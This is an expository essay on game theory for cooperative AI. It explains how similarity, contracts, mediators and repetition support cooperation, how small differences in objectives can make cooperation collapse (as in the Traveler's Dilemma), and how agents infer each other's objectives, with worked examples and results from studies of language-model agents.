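Suppose Ann thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she and Ben will both cooperate, a 40 per cent chance that both will defect, and a 10 per cent chance of each mixed case. If she cooperates, she rules out the cases in which she defects, and the chance that Ben cooperates becomes 0.4/0.5, or 80 per cent. If she defects, it becomes 20 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs, she then expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.6 from defecting. An agent that did not treat its own choice as evidence about Ben's would put the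 chance at 50 per cent either way and defect.

Ann might hold such beliefs because she and Ben have the same maker, or because they found the same solution to a common problem. Meulemans and colleagues add that a world of similar agents takes less information to describe than a world of unrelated ones, so an agent that favours simple explanations will give some weight to similarity from the start.

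They proved that if such agents' hypotheses include the truth, their predictions eventually match what they observe, and each acts in the way that is best according to its own beliefs. But their beliefs about what they don't observe can still be wrong. If Ann and Ben always cooperate, Ann never finds out what Ben would have done in a round where she defected. Her belief that he would have defected too may be false, but nothing she sees will contradict it.

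*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents built on general-purpose AI models. In simple social dilemmas, agents that planned ahead consistently settled into stable cooperation, where classical game theory predicts mutual defection. The agents saw either a full history of their play with each other or a record of how each had played against the same computer-controlled characters. They received no similarity score. Agents that have played each other may have come to trust each other in more ordinary ways, so the records of play against third parties are the cleaner test of whether similarity explains the cooperation.

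### What rules can do

Rules can also make cooperation worthwhile for agents that neither resemble nor care about each other. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four devices for this, which work as follows in the prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs.

The simplest is repetition. Suppose Ann and Ben each cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good. A player who defects gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least 1/3, the same threshold as for λ and *b*. In this game, an agent that doesn't care about its partner can still have reason to cooperate if it is similar enough to its partner or likely enough to meet it again.

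In games with reputation, players change partners each round but can see how a new partner treated others, much as online buyers read a seller's reviews.

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. A lone defector then keeps 2 instead of 4, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of nothing. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

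A mediator acts for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Ann can then safely delegate, because the mediator won't cooperate on her behalf unless it also controls Ben's choice.

Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play each other in four social dilemmas with each device. They told each model to maximise its own points. Gemini 3 Flash counts as two of the six models, once with reasoning and once without. In the table, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 the result if everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happens when models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less.

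| Device | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column is the strongest evidence here that enforceable rules matter more than similar objectives. Without a device, selection removed the one model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, agents cooperated almost completely, even though they were selfish and under pressure to earn more.

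Theory alone wouldn't have predicted the ranking, because Tewolde and colleagues proved that each device can support full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that, for repetition and reputation, the players are sufficiently likely to play again. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand than reputation, which requires an agent to interpret a history and guess what it means for the future. Agents that saw more of this history did worse. The ranking applies only to one or two versions of each device, and a reputation system with an agreed standard of good behaviour might do much better.

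Cooperation based on similarity scores did well by comparison. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, its results ranged from worse than those of repetition to about as good as those of contracts, depending on how the researchers obtained the score. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

### Whether rules need a common interest

One reply is that agents must want such devices before they can benefit from them. Tewolde and colleagues' theorem applies only if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game. In their experiments, the models themselves proposed contracts and mediators and then voted on them. Universal defection also remained an equilibrium with every device. If a player expects the others to reject any contract and defect, it can do no better than to defect too.

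The reply is correct, but the common interest needed is small. Francis and Charles both wanted Milan for themselves, and no contract could have given it to both, but they could still have gained from a treaty that spared them a war. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma disagree about which of them should be the lone defector, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and that is enough for a contract. Tewolde is therefore right that such devices don't require agents to share values, only that everyone involved can gain, which is much more common.

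Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. The models in these experiments couldn't bribe the mediator, falsify their records or refuse to pay what they owed under a contract. Jervis's states had no such assurance about each other. An enforcer also has aims of its own, and somebody has to make sure it applies the rules honestly. Even reliable enforcement can serve the wrong people, for instance by helping agents fix prices at their customers' expense.

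Rules also cannot always replace a shared objective when the difficulty is finding a joint plan. Suppose two hunters who value only the sum of their payoffs (λ = 1) are stuck hunting hare. A contract that moves payoffs between them leaves every sum unchanged, so it gives neither a new reason to hunt stag. A mediator could help by choosing stag for both hunters if both delegate, and hare for the one who delegates if the other does not. Tewolde and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested selfish models on a stag hunt. Every device except contracts solved the problem for GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, perhaps because contracts were too complicated for these weaker models to reason about.

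## How much a small difference in objectives costs

Agents more often have nearly the same objectives than exactly the same ones. For example, two colleagues may both want a project to succeed, but each may also want slightly more of the credit. The effect of such a difference depends on the game. In the stag hunt, cooperation declines gradually as objectives move apart, because the confidence a hunter needs in its partner rises steadily as the caring weight λ falls. In some other games, even a very small difference eliminates cooperation.

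### The Traveler's Dilemma

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) describe two AI agents that provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus any bonus it gets. The agent whose part is worse gets a bonus of 4, or each gets 2 if the parts are equally good. The game is a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994 with a story about travellers claiming compensation for lost luggage.

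If Ann and Ben both choose 7, each gets 9. But if Ann drops to 6, the service gets worse by 1 and her bonus rises from 2 to 4, so she gets 10. Ben, still at 7, now gets only 6. His best reply is to go one below her, to 5, which gives him 9. Ann's best reply to 5 is 4, Ben's best reply to 4 is 3, and so on until one of them reaches 0. The other's best reply is then also 0.

Each agent ends up with 2 instead of 9. Both choosing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that 0 is also the only choice an agent can defend if it is sure that its partner is rational, sure that its partner is sure the agent is rational too, and so on.

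A bonus of 4 isn't very small when quality only goes up to 7, but the argument doesn't depend on that top level. If quality runs from 0 to 999 and the bonus is still 4, the agents disagree about at most 4 points out of roughly 1,000. Undercutting by one level still lowers quality by 1 and raises the undercutter's bonus by 2, so both agents still end up at 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that adding levels can bring the agents' objectives arbitrarily close to identical.

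The collapse is also sudden. If the bonus in the original game were 1.9, an agent that undercut would gain 0.95 and lose 1, so both agents could safely stay at 7. If the bonus were 2.1, the agent would gain 1.05, and the only equilibrium would be 0. The outcome depends on how the bonus compares with a single step in quality. When agents can lower quality by unnoticeably small amounts, almost any bonus is large enough to cause the collapse.

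People don't usually behave this way. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) cites many experiments in which people tended to cooperate in the Traveler's Dilemma and similar games. One plausible reason is that a player needs a lot of confidence in the other's reasoning to choose 0. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and Ann thinks Ben is equally likely to choose any level. Her best choice is then 96 or 97. Choosing 0 would make sense only if she expected Ben to undercut nearly all the way to 0.

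Software may not be protected in the same way. An agent that repeatedly adjusts its choice to whatever has recently given it the highest payoff doesn't need to model its partner, and it can take a hundred small steps without predicting where they lead. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms that consider only the learner's own payoff to end up at 0.

The remedies that work in the prisoner's dilemma also work here. For example, a contract requiring an agent that undercuts its partner to pay the partner 2 would be enough to keep both at 7. Nearly aligned agents therefore aren't bound to fail, but the example shows that giving each agent an objective very close to what people want, here a good service, isn't enough to make the agents provide it.

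### Measuring how closely objectives match

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formally defines how close agents' objectives are. It studies people who each delegate a decision to an AI agent, and it separates how similar the agents' objectives are, which it calls collective alignment, from how well the agents work together given those objectives. Collective alignment equals 1 if the agents have identical preferences, and 0 if one agent's gain is always the other's equal loss.

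The measure first puts each agent's payoffs on a common scale. In the version used in their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the agent's average payoff over all outcomes from each payoff, then divide the results by the square root of the sum of their squares. Without this step, two agents that agreed about everything would look very different if one's payoffs were all ten times larger than the other's.

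The table shows the result for the stag hunt with selfish hunters (λ = 0). Ann's average payoff is 2.5, which is divided by 3 to get her scaled payoff. The group column shows the average of the two scaled payoffs.

| Outcome | Ann's payoff | Ann, scaled | Ben, scaled | Group | Ann minus group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ann stag, Ben hare | 0 | −0.83 | 0.17 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
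| Ann hare, Ben stag | 3 | 0.17 | −0.83 | −0.33 | 0.50 |
| Both hunt hare | 3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

Ann's distance from the group is the square root of the sum of the squares in the last column, which is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. Ben's distance is the same. Collective alignment is 1 minus the average distance, so it is about 0.29. (If one agent's payoffs were on a larger scale than the other's, that agent would count for more in both averages.)

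The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 gives a distance of about 0.89 and an alignment of about 0.11. It makes sense that this alignment is lower than the hunters' 0.29. The hunters' alignment is low even though they agree on the best outcome, because the measure counts all four outcomes equally and they disagree sharply about the two in which they split up.

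Sourbut and colleagues deliberately count every outcome, arguing that how a game is likely to end doesn't change how far the players' preferences agree. This is reasonable, but it means the score can change without any change in what the agents should do. If each hunter could also burn down the forest, which would be terrible for both, their measured alignment would rise because they would agree strongly about the fire, but neither would have more reason to hunt stag.

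Something similar happens when the Traveler's Dilemma has more levels. Most of the variation in payoffs then comes from the quality of the service, which the agents value equally, and very little comes from the bonus.

| Number of quality levels | Collective alignment | Payoff to each at the top level | Payoff to each in the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 9 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 101 | 2 |
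| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1,001 | 2 |

With eight levels, the agents are about as well aligned as the stag hunters, although Conitzer and Oesterheld describe them as almost perfectly aligned. With 1,000 levels, they are almost perfectly aligned by either standard, yet they lose more than 99 per cent of what they could have had. Sourbut and colleagues use the Traveler's Dilemma to prove the general point by showing that, as the number of levels grows, alignment approaches 1 while the welfare lost in the only equilibrium approaches the maximum possible.

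High alignment does guarantee that some available outcome nearly satisfies every agent, though the agents may not reach it. If each agent in the prisoner's dilemma could have its own favourite outcome at the same time, each would be the lone defector and get 4, but the best average they can achieve is 3. Sourbut and colleagues proved that a gap of this kind is at most a certain multiple of 1 minus the alignment, so it disappears when alignment is perfect.

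The limit is loose for games this small. It allows a gap of up to 2.8 in the prisoner's dilemma, where the real gap is 1, and up to 2.1 in the stag hunt, where there is no gap because both hunters like the same outcome best.

Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each and found that average welfare rose fairly steadily with alignment. They held the agents' ability to cooperate at 0.9, which means they assumed that the agents closed at least 90 per cent of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome. The experiment therefore shows how much good outcomes depend on alignment when agents already cooperate well. Because it didn't test whether slightly misaligned agents will cooperate in the first place, it gives little reason to think that the Traveler's Dilemma is unusual.

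### How much agents must care about each other

Another approach is to calculate how much weight players must give the group's total payoff for some outcome with the highest total to be a Nash equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer add α times the total to each player's own payoff and call the smallest α that meets this condition the game's selfishness level. For two players, α corresponds to a caring weight of α/(1 + α), because the group's total already includes the player's own payoff.

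We can find the selfishness level by comparing what a player gains by abandoning the best outcome with what the group loses. In the Traveler's Dilemma, an agent that drops from 7 to 6 gains 1, and the total falls from 18 to 16. The agent stays at 7 only if 2α is at least 1. No other change requires a larger α, so the selfishness level is 1/2, which corresponds to λ = 1/3. The prisoner's dilemma has the same threshold.

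Apt and Schäfer's general formula for the selfishness level of the Traveler's Dilemma doesn't include the number of levels. Adding levels therefore doesn't change how much the agents need to care about each other, even though it raises collective alignment from 0.29 to 0.99. The selfishness level is the better predictor of whether they will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation becomes stable when λ reaches 1/3, where collective alignment is only 0.29, but in the Traveler's Dilemma cooperation can fail even when collective alignment is 0.99.

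The selfishness level concerns only the best outcome, however. The stag hunt has a level of 0, because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium, but selfish hunters may still end up hunting hares. In the Traveler's Dilemma, once λ reaches 1/3, the agents can settle at any quality from 0 to 7. If both are at 0, an agent that raises its quality alone doesn't improve the service and gives its partner the whole bonus.

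Some games have an infinite selfishness level, though this is less serious than it sounds. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose how much to fish in the same lake, and each unit of fishing yields 1 minus their total fishing. The group does best if the total is 1/2. But if Ann fishes slightly more than her half of that total, her gain is roughly proportional to the extra fishing, while the group's loss is proportional to the square of the extra. For a small enough increase, her gain therefore outweighs the group's loss however large α is, and only a player with λ = 1 has no reason to overfish.

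Yet the fishers lose very little when λ is slightly below 1. If both have the same caring weight, the total in the best equilibrium is 2/(3 + λ). At λ = 0.9 this is about 0.513, compared with 0.5 at λ = 1, and the combined catch is within a tenth of one per cent of the maximum. Even at λ = 0 the fishers get 89 per cent of it. The lake is infinitely worse than the Traveler's Dilemma by the selfishness level, but a small difference in objectives barely reduces the combined payoff in the lake, whereas it eliminates most of theקombined payoff in the Traveler's Dilemma.

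The harm from a small difference in objectives depends on how each player responds to the other. If Ben fishes more, each unit of Ann's fishing yields less, so her best reply is to fish less, which limits the damage. If Ben lowers his quality in the Traveler's Dilemma, Ann's best reply is to lower hers further, which gives him a reason to go lower still. The arms race between countries that would prefer peace follows the same pattern, but it starts with the countries' doubts about each other. Small differences seem most dangerous when one agent's small departure from cooperation gives the other a reason for a larger one.

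Adding players can lower or raise the selfishness level, depending on the game. Apt and Schäfer consider a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each cooperator gives up 1 and gives 2 to every other player. The selfishness level is 1 with two players and about 0.06 with ten, because each cooperator helps more people while giving up the same amount. In their public goods game, a central authority doubles everyone's contributions and shares the result equally. The level rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.98 with 100, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of what she puts in.

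### When caring more makes the worst outcome worse

Research on congestion games shows that bringing objectives closer together can do harm. In these games, players choose between resources, such as roads, that get slower as more players use them. The resources are linear if each extra user adds the same delay.

Researchers often compare the total delay in a game's worst equilibrium with the lowest total delay possible. For linear congestion games with selfish players, the ratio can be as high as 5/2. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, give the highest possible ratio when all the players are partly altruistic. In terms of the caring weight, it is

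(5 + 4λ) / (2 + λ).

This is 5/2 at λ = 0 and 3 at λ = 1, so drivers who all want to minimise everyone's total travel time can get stuck in a worse traffic pattern than selfish drivers ever would.

For example, Ann can drive to work on the North road, or take the South road and then a lane that only she uses. Ben can take the South road, or the North road and then a lane that only he uses. Each road takes 10 minutes with one car on it and 20 with two, and each lane takes 18.

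| Ann's route | Ben's route | Ann's time | Ben's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | South | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| South and lane | North and lane | 28 | 28 | 56 |
| North | North and lane | 20 | 38 | 58 |

Suppose both are taking the long way round, as in the second row. If Ann is selfish, she switches to the North road and saves 8 minutes. This delays Ben by 10 minutes, so he moves to the South road, which gives them the best pattern. But if Ann cares about the total, she doesn't switch, because switching alone would raise it from 56 to 58. Ben reasons in the same way, so both keep taking the long way round. This happens whenever λ is above 0.8. If the lanes took almost 20 minutes, the total would be almost three times the minimum, which is the worst that the formula allows.

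In Chen and colleagues' explanation of the general result, altruistic players reject some changes that selfish players would make, so more situations are stable. Some of the additional stable situations are bad but others are good, so the best equilibrium tends to improve as players become more altruistic. Chen and colleagues proved that its total delay is at most 2/(1 + λ) times the minimum, so at λ = 1 the best pattern is always an equilibrium.

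The effect also depends on each driver being a noticeable part of the traffic. If there are so many drivers that each one's effect is negligible, greater altruism improves even the worst equilibrium. With linear delays, the ratio is 4/3 for selfish drivers and falls to 1 when they are fully altruistic. With so many drivers, moving a few at a time can improve any traffic pattern that isn't already the best, without a large coordinated change.

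At λ = 1, Ann and Ben share an objective but lack a joint plan. Bilò and Vinci, in *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, study what happens if someone announces the best route for every player. Each player then weighs her own delay against the delay she would cause the others if they were following the announced plan, whatever they are actually doing. If players weigh the two equally, every equilibrium is optimal.

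In the example, the plan is for Ann to take the North road and Ben the South road. Ann no longer worries about delaying Ben on the North road, because the plan puts him on the South road. Under the plan, she would delay him by staying on the South road herself, so she switches. This remedy resembles team reasoning. It requires players to judge their effect on others by the plan rather than by what they see, which seems demanding when Ann can see Ben's car in front of her.

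### How a known difference limits honest talk

Agents whose objectives differ slightly may have no reason to mislead each other if there are only a few options, as in Aumann's game. But when the options vary continuously, any difference in objectives makes what they tell each other less precise.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed an informed sender who advises a receiver whose decision affects them both. Suppose Ben must decide how much to spend on a joint project, from £0 to £100. Ann knows the right amount, but Ben thinks every amount is equally likely. He wants to spend the right amount, while Ann wants him to spend £5 more than that. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between what Ben spends and what that person wants him to spend. Both know all of this except the right amount, which only Ann knows.

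Ann can't simply report the figure. If Ben believed her, she would say £55 when the right amount was £50. If he subtracted £5 from whatever she said, she would add £10. What she can do is tell him roughly where the amount lies. In the most informative equilibrium, she has three messages:

| Right amount | Ann's message | Ben spends |
|---|---|---|
| £0 to £13.33 | Low | £6.67 |
| £13.33 to £46.67 | Medium | £30 |
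| £46.67 to £100 | High | £73.33 |

Ben spends the midpoint of the range he hears. To see why Ann tells the truth, suppose that the right amount is £13.33, so she wants him to spend £18.33. He spends £6.67 if she says "low" and £30 if she says "medium". Both are £11.67 from what she wants, so she doesn't mind which she says. If the right amount is any lower, she prefers "low", and if it is slightly higher, she prefers "medium". She isn't tempted to exaggerate because the messages are so vague that doing so would raise Ben's spending by much more than £5.

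For Ann to be indifferent at each boundary, each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the difference in what they want. Let *b* be that difference as a fraction of the full scale, which is 0.05 here. If there are *N* ranges, the extra lengths add up to 4*b*(1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1)), or 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This has to leave some room for the lowest range, so *N* ranges are possible only if

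2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

The next table gives the maximum number of messages for several differences in objectives. Ben's typical error is the square root of the average squared distance between what he spends and the right amount.

| Difference in what they want | Distinguishable messages | Ben's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| £0.10 | 22 | £1.80 |
| £1 | 7 | £5.70 |
| £5 | 3 | £12.60 |
| £10 | 2 | £17.60 |
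| £25 or more | 1 | £28.90 |

With only one message, Ann can't tell Ben anything useful, so he spends £50 whatever the right amount is. Yet they still agree about a great deal. At a difference of £25, for example, both would much rather spend £90 than £10 if the right amount were £80.

Talk therefore gets worse gradually, without the sudden collapse seen in the Traveler's Dilemma. But even small differences in objectives cause surprisingly large errors. A disagreement over £1 leads to a typical error of nearly £6. For small differences, the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the difference, so halving the error requires making the difference about four times smaller.

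These figures also assume that Ann and Ben reach the most informative equilibrium. Sobel and Crawford showed that, before Ann learns the right amount, both prefer this equilibrium to the others, which gives them a reason to aim for it. But there is always an equilibrium in which Ben ignores Ann and she says nothing useful.

In every row with an exact difference, Ben would do better to let Ann decide for him. In the example, she would overspend by £5, whereas his typical error is £12.60 when he keeps the decision and asks for advice. Ann would also prefer to decide. An agent that keeps control because its partner's objective is slightly different may therefore lose more from poor information than it would from the difference. This result depends on Ben knowing that the difference is £5. If it might be £50, he has good reason to keep the decision.

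## How agents can learn whether their objectives match

To decide how far to rely on Ann, Ben needs some idea of what she wants. He can watch what she does, assume she values the same things he does, or look for a concession that a rival wouldn't make. If Ben is an AI agent, his developers can also train him with many kinds of partners, so he learns to act sensibly when he doesn't know what a partner wants.

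### Inferring objectives from behaviour

Suppose Ann thinks Ben is equally likely to be a friend, who would hunt stag with her, or a rival, who wouldn't. She sees him return a tool he had borrowed. She thinks a friend would do this 90 per cent of the time and a rival 30 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is a friend is now

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

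This is just enough for Ann to hunt stag even if she cares only about her own payoff (λ = 0). If Ben returns a second tool, the same calculation starting from 0.75 gives 0.9.

The evidence is strong because a friend is three times as likely as a rival to return the tool. But a patient rival would return it too, hoping to exploit Ann's trust later, when more is at stake. Suppose half of all rivals are patient and act exactly like friends in small matters. If Ben returns enough tools, Ann will be convinced that he isn't an impatient rival, but she still won't be able to tell whether he is a friend or a patient rival. She started out giving a 50 per cent chance that he was a friend and a 25 per cent chance that he was a patient rival, so her confidence that he is a friend can never rise above 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. At λ = 0 she will go on hunting hare however many tools he returns.

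Ann might learn more by choosing situations in which friends and rivals would act differently. *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar approach with simulated robots. One robot chose movements that would make the other robot's response differ as much as possible depending on the other robot's goal, and it identified that goal faster than when it moved at random. A patient rival could still pass such a test if it would lose more by failing than it could gain by cheating.

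Researchers call this kind of inference inverse game theory. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes the basic problem as finding payoffs that would make the players' observed choices a Nash equilibrium, given the rest of the game. Many different payoffs can fit the same choices. If Ann and Ben both hunt hare, they may simply prefer hare, or they may both want a stag and be stuck in the worse equilibrium. It therefore makes sense to consider several possibilities. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) describes a method that assigns probabilities to a range of possible objectives, and reports that this led to safer decisions than relying on a single best guess.

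It is also hard to separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others. If Ben often catches fish for Ann, he may care about her or just enjoy fishing. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied agents whose caring weight λ applies to the others' average reward and can be negative. They proved that watching one group generally leaves the agents' rewards ambiguous, but that watching each agent in two sufficiently different groups can resolve this. For example, if Ben fishes just as often when his partner is Cara, who hates fish, he probably enjoys fishing.

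The proof assumes that the agents already know one another's rewards, and that each agent's λ is the same towards all the others. If Ben is fond of Ann and indifferent to Cara, we learn little about how he will treat Ann by watching him with Cara.

An agent's behaviour also depends on what it believes. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) describes a simulation of two cars that each misjudged which lane the other was heading for. Both drove too cautiously and got stuck. An observer who assumed the cars knew each other's aims might conclude that both wanted to stay in their lanes, when one was trying to change lanes.

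Khan and colleagues' method estimates each car's objective and its belief about the other car's objective. Its first explanation was wrong because several combinations of objectives and beliefs fitted what the cars had done so far. The method eventually identified the correct explanation, that one car was holding back because of a mistaken belief about the other.

### When both agents are learning

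Inference gets harder when the other agent is learning too. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2025) simulates a person and a computer landing a spacecraft together. The person controls the craft's angle and the computer controls its thrust. Both want to reach the same spot, but the person knows only the spot's horizontal position and the computer knows only its vertical position, so each has to infer the missing coordinate from the other's actions.

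Suppose each agent assumes that the other already knows both coordinates. If the computer misjudges the horizontal position and therefore applies the wrong thrust, the person will treat that thrust as information about the vertical position. In the simulation, these mistakes made the craft land in the wrong place, even though the agents had the same objective. It landed closer to the target when each agent also tracked what the other had probably learned so far, which Soltanian and Zhang call peer-aware estimation.

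They also simulated 300 encounters at a crossroads between two cars, neither of which knew how aggressively the other would drive.

| How the cars learned about each other | Collisions in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| No learning needed, since each knew the other's aims | 0 |
| Each assumed that the other already knew its aims | 12 |
| Peer-aware estimation | 4 |
| Peer-aware estimation, and driving so as to reveal one's aims | 0 |

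In the last row, each car gave some weight to correcting the other's estimate of it. With a much lower weight, there was one collision. The method requires each agent to know how the other learns and what the other initially believed. Two copies of a program could easily meet this condition, but a car and a human driver might not.

Accidents create a further problem. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which any intended action might come out as its opposite. When Ben appears to defect, Ann has to judge whether he meant to. If errors occur with probability ε and she had expected him to cooperate with probability *p*, the probability that he meant to cooperate is

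*p*ε / (*p*ε + (1 − *p*)(1 − ε)).

With ε at 0.1, the probability that the defection was an accident is 0.68 if *p* is 0.95, but only 0.31 if *p* is 0.8. Ann should think it was probably an accident only if *p* is above 1 − ε.

Mahadew and Shock compared agents that reason about intentions with simpler ones that take every action at face value. The agents that reason about intentions generally did better against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies its partner's last move. They also cooperated more with each other when 5 per cent of actions went wrong. But as the error rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent, cooperation between them fell to a quarter of rounds, and they scored worse than the simpler agents. If Ben defects by accident and Ann retaliates because she thinks he meant it, Ben has good evidence that she is hostile, and his response then seems to confirm her suspicion.

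An agent that correctly identifies a cooperative partner may still not cooperate with it. In simulations from *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), agents with little concern for others mostly failed to cooperate after learning that their partner was cooperative. We should expect this of selfish players in a game like the prisoner's dilemma.

### Assuming that others value the same things

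If Ann has never seen Ben act, she might assume that he likes what she likes. This is called projection, and it can be a reasonable starting point when agents have similar origins.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) used projection in agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Other researchers had made such agents cooperate by giving each some concern for the others' rewards, but this required each agent to see those rewards, which real agents usually can't. Mohamed and colleagues had each agent learn which events earned it a reward and use this to estimate the others' rewards from what happened to them. An agent that had gained a reward of 1 from eating an apple would count an apple eaten by another agent as a reward of 1 for that agent.

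In one of their games, five agents are in a locked room. Pulling a lever subtracts 1 from an agent's reward. If at least three agents pull it, the door opens and any agent standing at the door earns 10. The best possible total is 17 (2 × 10 − 3), with three agents at the lever and two at the door. Agents that cared only about themselves never learned to pull the lever. The best projecting agents reached 17, as did agents that could see everyone's true rewards. Projection also worked about as well as seeing the true rewards in a game where someone has to clean a river so that apples can grow. In a third game, where agents have to avoid overharvesting, agents that could see the true rewards collected more than projecting agents.

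Projection was a safe assumption in these games because every agent got the same reward for the same event. Mohamed and colleagues also tested three kinds of concern for others in a version of the river game where two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1.

| Kind of concern | Poorest agent's return, true rewards | Poorest agent's return, projection |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting others to do well | 1 | 101 |
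| Balancing one's own rewards against others' | 16 | 121 |
| Disliking inequality | 117 | 224 |

The projecting agents divided the proceeds more evenly and produced a similar total, but this doesn't show that projection is harmless when values differ, because the agents that could see the true rewards didn't act on the difference either. In every version, the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the rest, so the projecting agents lost nothing by overlooking the difference. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't settle whether projection would mislead agents that otherwise respond to such differences. All five agents also valued apples, and the method cannot handle a partner whose rewards come from entirely different events.

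Ann also can't learn from projection how much Ben cares about her. She may correctly guess that a hare is worth 3 to him, as it is to her, and still not know his λ. If she assumes his λ equals hers, she will trust him more the more she cares about him, so she could end up trusting a rival or distrusting a friend.

Language models also seem to project their own objectives onto others. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro play two economic games without knowing each other's payoffs. In their written reasoning, the agents consistently assumed that the others' payoffs were like their own. Kundu and colleagues found that models also tend to overrate their similarity to other models.

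In one of Yao and colleagues' games, two firms each choose how much to sell, and each earns 15 minus the two firms' total quantity on every unit it sells. At the Nash equilibrium, each sells 5 units and earns 25. If each sold 3.75 units, each would earn about 28. The agents moved from 5 to 3.75 units over five rounds, and their assumption about each other was correct.

When the results contradicted the assumption, the agents gave less weight to the other firm's payoff. If the firms were very different, cooperation stopped abruptly. Suppose Ben's firm earns 9 minus the total quantity on each unit, while Ann's still earns 15 minus the total. At the Nash equilibrium, Ann sells 7 units and earns 49. If she treated Ben's firm as identical to hers and both sold 3.75 units, she would earn about 28. Yao and colleagues' prompts explained how cooperation could benefit everyone, so the experiment is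 better evidence of how models guess unknown payoffs than of how often they would cooperate unprompted.

### Concessions that a rival wouldn't make

A friendly agent can show its intentions by making a concession large enough that a hostile agent wouldn't make it, but small enough that a friendly one will take the risk. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when this is possible between states that distrust each other.

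*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) presents Kydd's model as a game with two rounds. In the second round, an agent gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if it cooperates alone. A friendly agent gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a partner who cooperates. A hostile agent gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by *s*, which represents that round's stakes.

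Suppose each agent thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the other is friendly. In a single round, a friendly agent would cooperate only if this chance were at least 1/2. With two rounds, the agents can treat cooperation in the first as proof of friendliness, and friendly agents can then cooperate in the second if both cooperated in the first. The table shows what an agent can expect over both rounds if everyone else follows this plan.

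| Stakes (*s*) | Friendly agent cooperates first | Friendly agent defects first | Hostile agent cooperates first | Hostile agent defects first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

For example, when *s* is 1, a hostile agent that cooperates in the first round gets 1 from a friendly partner and −1 from a hostile one, or −0.33 on average. It can then exploit a friendly partner in the second round, which adds 2 × 1/3, for a total of 0.33. If it defects in the first round instead, it gets 0.67 on average and nothing afterwards. It therefore defects at once, while a friendly agent cooperates, so each learns whether the other is friendly or hostile.

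When *s* is 0.3, a hostile agent also prefers to cooperate first, as the patient rival did with the borrowed tools, but even a friendly agent won't risk cooperating first when *s* is 3.

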